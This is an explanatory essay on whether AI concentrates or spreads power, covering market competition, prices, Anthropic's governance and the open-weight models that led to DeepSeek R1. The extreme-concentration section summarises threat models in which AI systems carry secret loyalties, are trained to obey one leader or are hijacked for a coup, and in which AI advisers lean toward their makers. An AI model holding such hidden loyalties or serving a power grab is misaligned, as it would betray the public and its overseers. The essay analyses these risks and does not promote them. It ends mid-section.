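# Does AI concentrate power or spread it? How two camps read the record of 2020 to 2026

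## The two camps and what they disagree about

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects which companies earn the profits, which states can coerce others, and how much say ordinary people keep over their own lives. Researchers, executives and officials disagree about whether it concentrates power or spreads it. One camp thinks that AI is concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals, or soon will. The other expects AI to follow the same path as electricity and the internet, with many developers learning to build it, most people using it, or its effects arriving slowly enough for laws and institutions to adapt.

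*Centralization camp* and *diffusion camp* are shorthand for these two ranges of opinion. Neither is an organisation or has a common programme, and several of the best-known participants, including the heads of large AI companies, hold views from both.

A few technical terms recur in the argument. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one in 2026. A *closed model*, such as Anthropic's Claude models, runs only on computers that its developer or a partner company controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. An *open-weight model*, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, alter and run these weights, though the developer may keep the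 training data and code private. The *lag* is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

*Compute* is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI, and analysts often count it in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. *Hyperscalers* are the largest owners of data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Much of the dispute is about how fast that loop would run.

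### Corporate power

The simplest argument that AI concentrates power starts with who owns the industry. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, made this argument in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. By its account, researchers saw around 2012 that they could greatly improve existing algorithms just by giving them more data and compute. The big technology companies already had both. They hired the people who could exploit the discovery, and their laboratories came to dominate the main research conferences. In early 2023 several challengers seemed about to break their dominance, but two years later AI Now found the list of leading players little changed: Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI with Microsoft behind it, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google behind it.

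That list could also be read as a sign of competition, since OpenAI and Anthropic are challengers, and someone who looked at their products rather than their investors might count two new competitors. AI Now's financial doubts have also held up poorly. In 2025 it saw a bubble, with no profitable use of the technology in sight. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and its latest quarter showed a positive adjusted operating income, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The argument about concentration survives this mistake because a profitable industry with few leading firms is, if anything, a better example of corporate power than an unprofitable one.

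AI Now also objects that banks, employers and immigration authorities use automated systems to judge people who often do not know about the systems and cannot contest the results. This shifts power towards whoever deploys a system, whether or not it works well. Competition between developers would do little to address this complaint, because a job applicant rejected by a program is no better off if the employer could have bought it from six suppliers instead of two.

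### Extreme concentration

Other writers in the centralization camp have in mind a more drastic outcome than monopoly, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on which global problems to work on, sets out the reasoning in *Extreme power concentration*. The nonprofit grants that power today is very unequal but still spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

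The argument that AI concentrates power starts from the fact that large undertakings need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and Amazon employs 1.5 million, and a leader has to convince a workforce of that size that the undertaking is at least acceptable. A leader with an AI workforce would not have to convince anybody. Automation would also move income from workers to the owners of capital. The largest gains would go to whoever has the best systems, and developers already use some models that they have not released. Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap further, because the first developer to automate AI research might improve its models so quickly that rivals never catch up. According to 80,000 Hours, this would require either a very large initial boost for the leader or rivals that start a long way behind.

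At this stage a few organisations would hold most of what 80,000 Hours calls "the power to get stuff done", but they would not yet govern anyone. Political control could follow in several ways:

- **Power grabs.** Someone uses AI to seize an existing institution. A head of state might have the army's autonomous systems trained to obey him personally, a company might build in a secret loyalty to itself, or a hacker might take the systems over. Any of them could then attempt a coup without needing soldiers to go along.
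- **Economic forces.** Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes. The reason weakens if AI companies come to supply most of the revenue.
- **Epistemic interference.** People lose the ability to see what is happening and to organise against it, because developers work in secret, events move too fast, or the AI advisers on which everyone relies lean towards their makers' interests.

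Each of these makes the others easier. Wealth buys influence, for instance, and control of a government helps to control information.

This is a forecast, and 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes "quite speculative". It also lists ways the forecast could fail. Self-improvement might stall, letting those behind catch up. Electorates, courts and the press have strong reasons to defend their own power and might succeed. Someone trying to seize power might hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on them. The scenarios in which a single company or state ends up dominant depend most on recursive self-improvement. If no developer gains a long lead, rival AI workforces can check one another. Workers would still lose bargaining power, since that requires only automation.

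In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist, adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber. They call a concentration of power extreme only when three conditions are met together. AI must enable one actor or a small group to *acquire power*, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. The actor or group must use that power to severely *disempower a majority* of people. The result must also become *entrenched*, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

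In their account, an actor could acquire power through better models, more chips, or by gaining more than others from AI that everyone can use. For example, a developer might make its systems widely available and still capture almost all of the economic benefit. Disempowerment could take the form of surveillance, lost wages, military coercion or control of information. Entrenchment could become easier because rulers have so far depended on generals, officials and workers who could withdraw their cooperation, and loyal AI systems might end that dependence.

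The definition is strict. A company that dominates the AI market has gained power, but regulators can still break it up and its customers can still vote. Most of what worries AI Now is serious but not extreme in Stead and Hobbs's sense. The small number of suppliers is therefore good evidence for AI Now's position but only weak evidence for the 80,000 Hours position.

### Slow adoption

The diffusion camp's best-known text is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They divide technological change into stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns methods into products that people and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision to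 use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption grows. They argue that a technology affects society when it diffuses, and that every earlier stage has speed limits.

Electrification is their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing it until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, changed how they hired and trained workers, and gave them more autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same kinds of obstacles slow AI. AlphaZero took a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, but self-driving cars took more than two decades of a similar feedback loop because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Much of an organisation's knowledge is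 also unwritten, so each sector, and sometimes each firm, has to work out its own uses for AI.

They do not accept that generative AI is an exception. Surveys found that 40% of US adults had adopted it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for personal computers. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that computers were much more expensive than chatbots, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each.

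*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduces the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain separates a gain in AI capability from its effect on society, and that people can intervene all along it. It argues that this would remain true even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many of the limits on such systems lie outside them. This directly contradicts the view of 80,000 Hours, because if the limits are external, a developer that races ahead in the laboratory still has to wait for customers, regulators and generals.

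That reassurance has limits. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that someone who wants to use AI to attack does not need to go through slow organisational adoption. A coup falls between such an attack and ordinary organisational use. A plotter can seize an army's autonomous weapons only after the army has adopted them, which takes time unless military rivalry speeds it up. A developer that uses its best unreleased model for its own purposes has much less to wait for.

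The two sides also mean different things by power. Narayanan and Kapoor define it as the ability to modify one's environment, and they use this definition to show that technology has made humanity as a whole far more powerful. Stead and Hobbs mean what one actor can do over the resistance of others. A technology can increase everyone's power in the first sense while making power in the second sense much more unequal, so the historical rise in human capability does not settle whether AI concentrates power or spreads it.

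The slow-adoption argument draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which Wellisz (2024) reviewed in *Tomorrow's Electricity* for the International Monetary Fund. Ding argues that nations rise by getting a general-purpose technology into use across many sectors, rather than by dominating a few leading industries, as the usual theory holds. Narayanan and Kapoor adopt his point that countries differ greatly in their capacity to do this. But Ding's theory explains how some states come to outrank others. A country that works AI into its factories and hospitals faster than its rivals gains on them, so broad use at home is compatible with a concentration of power among nations.

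### Rivals and open models

Another argument for diffusion depends on competition between developers, and would hold even if adoption were fast. David Sacks, then the White House special adviser on AI, made it in an August 2025 post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He wrote that five American companies were repeatedly overtaking one another with models of similar ability, and that open models offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. People who feared a rapid take-off had instead predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) concluded that competing models were diffusing power.

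Sacks was more cautious than his admirers. He wrote that the race could change and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. His evidence shows that no developer had pulled far ahead by mid-2025, but people still did most AI research then, so that evidence can't show what happens as AI takes over more of the research.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who left Meta to found his own company, makes a bolder prediction. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*), he compared AI to the infrastructure of the early internet. In the late 1990s, anyone who started a website had to buy proprietary computers and operating systems from firms such as Sun Microsystems. A few years later, cheap standard hardware and open-source software had replaced them. LeCun expects the same for AI and calls it inevitable.

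Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, draws the opposite lesson from much the same history. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) writes that the openness of the internet "was not inevitable", because particular people, among them Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, designed it so that nobody needed permission to build on it. He thinks AI developers are now making different choices. Another objection to LeCun's analogy is the cost of compute. Kahn reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open models only partly address the concentration of economic power, because somebody still has to pay for the compute to train and run them. LeCun says that most countries may lack the money or the talent to build their own large language model. His answer is Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world would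 train a shared model together while each keeps control of its own data. The project needs a lot of organising, and he asks governments to support it, which is somewhat at odds with the word "inevitable".

### Two meanings of diffusion

People on all sides use "diffusion" for two different things. *Capability spread* is growth in the number of developers who can build or run a strong model. *Adoption* is when people, firms and governments start using AI in their work. LeCun's forecast is about capability spread, while Ding's theory is about adoption.

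Adoption can spread without capability, as it has in Britain. British firms and consumers use American frontier models, and in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to one of them, Anthropic's Fable 5. The British government has since been assessing how much harm losing such models altogether would do to the country, according to a Financial Times story that Kahn summarises. Widespread use had made Britain more dependent on a few foreign suppliers. Capability can also spread without adoption, since a strong open-weight model may be free for anyone to download while most offices carry on as before. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor insist that adoption means use, not availability.

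Advocates often switch between the two meanings. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from more than two hundred companies and organisations, describes diffusing AI into factories, hospitals and farms, which is adoption. But its policy requests are about capability spread: no premature restrictions on open models, and more compute for startups and researchers. The signers promise that competition will keep the gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". They include Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which own much of the hardware on which customers would run open models. The signers stand to profit if policymakers accept their argument, though that does not make it wrong.

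Mark Zuckerberg's essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, shows why the distinction matters. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposes to prevent concentration by giving everyone "superintelligence", AI beyond human capacity. He argues that the courts would become unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one. However, he mainly describes a personal agent from Meta, with a free basic version and an auction for people who want more compute. Enormous numbers of people would use it, but Meta would still run the service. It could even fit the case Stead and Hobbs describe, in which a developer gives everyone access and keeps most of the benefit. The superintelligent lawyers would also be unequal, because Zuckerberg expects the authorities to have more compute than private individuals and, in some cases, more advanced models.

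### Fear, forecast and remedy

Almost everyone in this debate worries about concentrated power. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among AI's risks, beside inequality, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding, and they think such risks matter far more than runaway superintelligence if AI is a normal technology. LeCun told the UN that it would be very dangerous for democracy and cultural diversity if a handful of companies' systems filtered all the information people receive. Sacks thinks the most likely dystopia is one in which corporate and state power combine. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in August 2026 that he worried, as one camp does, about a few companies or people controlling AI, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. In the same interview, he said that AI's economic effects were arriving more slowly than he had expected, which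 matches the other camp's forecast.

Whether concentration would be bad, whether it is likely, and what to do about it are separate questions, and people who agree on the first two still disagree on the third. Konwinski favors openness even though he believes that frontier research is already being closed off inside a few private laboratories. He wants a well-funded public research commons, with enough compute for independent scientists to work at the frontier, rather than strict control of those laboratories.

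Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but his greatest fear, according to his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority. He would keep advanced chips out of China, stop companies there from training models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejects a ban on open-weight models, but he worries that they could help someone make a biological weapon, which is a fear of AI spreading too much. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes that summer's essays and petitions as competing theories of danger. Sacks, quoted by Kahn, says Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute; we believe it is too powerful to centralize."

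Remedies can work against one another. Licensing powerful models, or limiting who may have them, might contain a dangerous system, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that it would also leave fewer companies in the market and expose more users to the same flaw. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan went further and wrote that many proposed defences against superintelligence require concentrating both corporate and government power. He and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, by which they mean strengthening hospitals, power grids, the press and other institutions so that they can absorb harm from any source. They admit that some of their measures, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one appeared.

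80,000 Hours faces a similar difficulty, because closer government oversight of AI companies might stop a corporate power grab but make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. Several of its proposals would suit the diffusion camp, including wide access to the best models whenever that is safe, and data centres in democracies outside the United States. The remaining disagreement is largely about the forecast, especially recursive self-improvement. Even so, in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, on the points where the two groups agree.

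## Competition among the leading AI companies

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, no other company sold a comparable model. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were taking first place from one another within weeks, and older capabilities had become very cheap. The diffusion camp emphasizes this rivalry, while the centralization camp emphasizes how few companies are competing.

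### Who reached the frontier

OpenAI's advantage lasted about three years. GPT-4 had a large lead when it came out in March 2023, but Anthropic's Claude 2 was comparable within six months, as the investment writer Philipp Dubach notes in *Is AI Really Eating the World?* (2025). Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic only in 2021. Google merged its two AI laboratories in 2023 and announced its first Gemini model that December. Elon Musk started xAI the same year, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 led the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Meta competed by publishing the weights of its Llama models. In August 2025 Sacks counted five American companies with models of similar ability.

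Fifteen months later the group had shrunk. Meta's Llama 4 had already disappointed in April 2025. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026. In late October neither Meta nor xAI had a model above 50 points on the Artificial Analysis index, where the leader had 58. Google nearly dropped out too, going more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class until Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 30 September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google back among the top three laboratories.

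Smaller challengers fared worse. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI each trained their own large models, but in 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's founders, Amazon hired Adept's and Google hired Character.AI's, in deals that also licensed the startups' technology.

The diffusion camp can cite xAI's rise from nothing to first place in about two years as evidence that the industry was not closed to newcomers. But Musk was the richest person in the world when he started xAI, and it still ended up as a division of a larger company. Anthropic is a better example of successful entry because its founders started without a fortune or data centres, though they did need very large sums from Amazon and Google.

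### First place in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into one score and replaces the tests as models outgrow them. Claude Fable 5.1 led on 1 September with 66, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), but that figure comes from an older version of the index and does not compare with later ones. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge in nine tests. The best scores of the three leading companies on that version were:

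| Date (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | Gemini 4 Argon: 50 |
| 28 October | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 59 |
| 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra: second place, between 61 and 65 | Gemini 4 Neon: 61 |

Anthropic led the new version for one day before Google took first place, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic regained the lead in November with Fable 5.2, which scored 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Google then released Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which came third, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

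Other tests rank different models first. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields where it expects frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering.

All this is good evidence that no company had moved far ahead of its closest rivals by the end of 2026, at least in the models it sold. It is weaker evidence that the public could use the best models, since Google opened Carbon, the top-ranked model, only to selected users at launch. The index also covers only released models, so a developer could have had a lead in its own laboratory that the index did not measure. The changes at the top on these dates involved the same three companies. A cut-off five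 points below the leader would have excluded Google on 27 October and included it the next day, but would not have included a fourth company on either date.

### Prices

Developers charge by the *token*, a fragment of a word, and usually quote a price per million tokens. The fairest way to measure price changes is to compare models of equal capability. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* did this for models at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The price of using a model of that quality fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop.

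OpenAI's prices fell by 97% between the launch of GPT-3 and August 2025, according to a TechCrunch report that Dubach cites. This understates the change, because customers in 2025 were also getting a far better model. In March 2026, Dubach (2026), in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, compared a small Qwen 3.5 model from the Chinese company Alibaba with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen matched Sonnet on some benchmarks for 10 cents per million input tokens, against $3 for Sonnet, but a small model can match a larger one on a few tests and still fail at longer work. In a more recent comparison that does not depend on hand-picked tests, Neon matched Carbon's overall score three weeks after Carbon took first place, at less than half the cost per task, measured at Carbon's full price.

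Prices for the highest-scoring models, by contrast, have risen. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges. In October it was the most expensive of the ten highest-scoring models that Artificial Analysis compared, at an average of $13.04 per task in the index. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task. Its price per token is four times the median for comparable models, and it uses a large number of tokens.

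This hardly matters to many customers, because they can accept a slightly less capable model. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored within three points of Opus 5.5 and cost $1.27 a task, compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5. Kan and colleagues argue that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

The diffusion camp can fairly conclude that today's best capabilities will soon be cheap. Whether that spreads power depends on what people use the models for. Someone who wants a letter translated needs only a good enough model and benefits whenever prices fall. A trading firm or an intelligence agency needs a better model than its opponent's, so a cheap model that matches last year's best gives it little protection against an opponent who can pay for this year's. In Stead and Hobbs's terms, power over the resistance of others depends partly on the gap between users, and rising prices for the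 best models may widen that gap even as ordinary access improves.

Customers appear to switch between AI companies. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, which was slow growth by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Some observers attribute it to the season instead. If Mowshowitz is right, even a leading company can lose business within months when its models disappoint.

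### The cost of staying in the contest

Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. In late 2025 Dubach cited an estimate that $500 million was enough to build a frontier model, and thought that only a few dozen organisations in the world could risk that much. Developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run, so their total spending on infrastructure is a better guide to the current cost of competing.

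The four big cloud companies spent more than $200 billion on infrastructure in 2024 and were due to spend over $300 billion in 2025, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (Fortune, 2025). For 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend $745 billion (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, which has rented most of its computers, plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), though Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. These totals cover serving customers as well as training, so they overstate what a newcomer would need for one good model and are closer to what it would need to keep up afterwards.

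Anton Korinek, an economist, and Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher, explained in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) why costs of this kind favour large firms. Training a model is a fixed cost, paid once however many people use the model, while running it costs comparatively little per use. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per task to run, a developer that sells 100 million tasks has an average cost of $11 per task. One that sells 10 billion has an average cost of $1.10 and can charge a price at which the smaller firm would lose money. Korinek and Vipra also described *economies of scope*, which arise because the same general model serves programmers, lawyers and hospitals, so a company that sells to all of them spreads the training cost more widely. They found fierce competition among the leading developers at the time, but expected these cost advantages to push the market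 towards concentration.

By their argument, falling prices can be a sign of healthy competition and also drive out weaker competitors. If customers regard models as interchangeable, rivals will cut prices towards the cost of running them, and nobody will recover the cost of training. Companies with other income can bear these losses for longer. The AI Now Institute argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are in the best position, because developers rent ever more computing power from them whichever model succeeds.

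The 2026 record only partly fits this. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, so at least one developer without its own cloud business was charging enough to cover the costs included in that measure. Evans also said he saw no network effects or winner-takes-all effects in AI models, and no lasting barrier to entry apart from capital.

The need for capital can still keep almost all newcomers from competing. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, so its customers were by then paying for much of what it spent. A newcomer has no such customers and would have to raise the money from investors. Some investors will provide large sums to companies that are already famous, as Anthropic and SpaceX were when they went public. Anthropic's listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, passing the $75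 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

Hard competition among three firms has so far been enough to keep prices down. It protects less against the dangers that most worry the centralization camp, because three boards can adopt similar rules about who may use their models and for what, and a government that wants to control access has only three companies to pressure.

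### If the boom ends

Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railroad age could let the dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

*Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, gives the railroad history in more detail. After the Panic of 1873 many American lines went bankrupt, and financiers such as J.P. Morgan reorganised them. By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, so the public still had the railroads but used them on terms set by a few owners. CITP thinks the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier infrastructure booms are missing this time. But it says the research behind open-weight models might survive a crash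 as a "stranded asset" that others could build on cheaply, if regulation supports it.

Large technology companies might acquire AI startups without formally taking them over. In January 2026 Advisor Perspectives (2026) predicted that they would keep hiring startups' staff and licensing the startups' technology, as in the Inflection deal, to avoid the attention of competition authorities. If confidence in AI fell, these companies could choose among startups selling at low prices.

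The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, defends such purchases. It cites studies in which technologies became more widely used and cited after a large technology company bought them, and it calls this diffusion. AEI may well be right about adoption, but that does not address Wheeler's concern about how many independent companies remain, because a product can reach more people even when the number of owners falls.

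It is harder to predict which companies would be buyers. The large cloud companies have profits from other businesses. Anthropic has a lot of cash, but even with the proceeds of its listing, it could cover only about a quarter of the commitments that Mowshowitz counts, so it depends on continued revenue growth. Suppliers also invest in the developers that buy from them, which ties their finances together. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) warns that people who own no AI shares would bear some of the risk of a downturn.

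### Four possible markets

Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, argues in *Who Wins AI?* (2026) that the structure of the market is not yet settled. Gahntz describes four scenarios, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Each scenario fits some of the facts of 2026.

- *Generic AI* (interchangeable models, low capital barriers). Training and running a capable model becomes cheap, and many companies catch up, much as generic drug makers do when a patent expires. The steep fall in the price of older capabilities fits this scenario, as do the developers that publish open-weight models. The spending plans of the leading companies do not.
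- *Brent Crude AI* (interchangeable models, high capital barriers). Models resemble oil, with little to choose between one supplier's product and another's, but only very large companies can afford to drill. The one-point gaps of late October and the hyperscalers' $745 billion are what one would expect to see here.
- *Specialized Frontiers* (distinct models, low capital barriers). General models become much alike, but companies with special data or close ties to an industry keep an advantage in their own field. Six different models shared first place across the nine tests in the October index, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led a test of coding. Still, these are general models from large or well-funded developers, so they say little about whether smaller specialists can prosper.
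- *Big AI* (distinct models, high capital barriers). Each generation needs more compute, data and money than the last, and the best model is worth paying extra for. Fable 5.2's price and Anthropic's compute plans fit this one.

The market in late 2026 is probably a mixture. Below the frontier, it already looks something like Generic AI. At the frontier, the capital barrier is plainly high, and it is unclear whether the leading models will become interchangeable. Three companies are within a few points of each other, which suggests that they will. But some customers are willing to pay $26.54 for a task that another good model does for a fraction of that, which suggests that the models are not yet interchangeable for certain work.

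Gahntz says that, of the four scenarios, only Big AI would justify the very high valuations of the frontier laboratories, so investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November were in effect betting on that scenario. None of the four removes the risk of concentration. In all of them, the companies that provide chips and computing power do well, even when model developers do not.

### Who controls the companies

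Even in a market with several competitors, a few individuals can hold a great deal of power if few people control each company. Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled Meta through shares with extra votes. A nonprofit foundation has appointed the board of OpenAI's business since a restructuring in October 2025. Anthropic's arrangements are the most elaborate, and its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes them in detail.

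Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. It has five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The November version of the prospectus, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives each class these votes:

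| Class | Holder | What the holder decides |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, but has no vote on general shareholder matters |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | Casts 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public shareholders, and the co-founders as individuals | Casts the remaining 49.9% |
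| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Has no vote, except where the law requires one |

The public can therefore buy a share of the profits but very little influence. The filing warns that holders of Class A shares will generally be unable to affect any outcome, however they vote. The one exception is if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their Class F share, in which case its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Even then, the founders would have some say, because they each own about 240 million Class A shares.

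Founder control is common in the industry. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's founders have unusually secure control, though, because their controlling vote does not depend on their wealth. Each has promised to give away 80% of their equity. They would lose the votes on the Class A shares they give away, but the founders' company would keep the 50.1% vote.

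The more unusual part is the trust, which Anthropic described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. Their power over the board would grow until they chose a majority of its directors. Four of the seats are filled. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others are the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. On paper the trust can replace most of the directors if the company puts profit ahead of its purpose. But Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay.

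The structure also complicates AI Now's description of Anthropic as a challenger with Amazon and Google behind it. The two companies own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power, but their Class N shares give them almost no vote. Any influence they have over Anthropic comes from contracts and its need for their data centres. That is mildly reassuring for someone worried about Big Tech, but less so for someone worried about power in very few hands, because seven founders and four trustees hold the deciding votes.

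The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the founders' share lapses. He thinks the trust is well suited to overseeing a company but not to judging the safety of AI.

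## DeepSeek R1 and the supply of open-weight models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, so their customers depend on the terms those companies set. Open-weight models let customers avoid that dependence, as long as someone keeps publishing good ones. The most famous release came on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company then little known outside the industry, published the weights of its R1 model.

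### Early open models and the "no moat" memo

OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but offered GPT-3 only as a service and licensed the model itself exclusively to Microsoft. Outsiders who wanted to study a model of that size had to wait until 2022 for Meta's OPT and for BLOOM, which a large community of researchers trained together. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins its timeline of key open-weight releases with LLaMA, from February 2023.

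Meta gave LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to copy. Programmers quickly began to adapt them. A Stanford team spent less than $600 turning the smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca by training it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*.

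That May, SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". A moat, in business slang, is an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. The memo argued that hobbyists were solving in weeks, on ordinary computers, problems that Google still regarded as major projects, and that few people would pay for a restricted model once a free one was nearly as good. It advised Google to work with the open community instead of trying to outpace it.

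The memo's commercial forecast was wrong, or at least very early, as Anthropic's revenue shows. Its technical evidence also supported a narrower claim than the one in its title. Alpaca and similar models showed that adapting a model is cheap, but they all started from weights that Meta had paid to train. R1 became important because DeepSeek had trained the underlying model itself.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

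In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out many steps before it answers. OpenAI hid the raw steps and disclosed little about the training. Four months later DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, against 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. It also released a paper on the method and six smaller models distilled from R1 by training existing Qwen and Llama models on its output.

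DeepSeek started from V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. It first produced a trial version, R1-Zero, through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful behaviour more likely (Guo and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). R1-Zero had no sample solutions to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a program set the reward using simple rules. It compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code that the model had written, and it also checked that the reasoning followed the required format.

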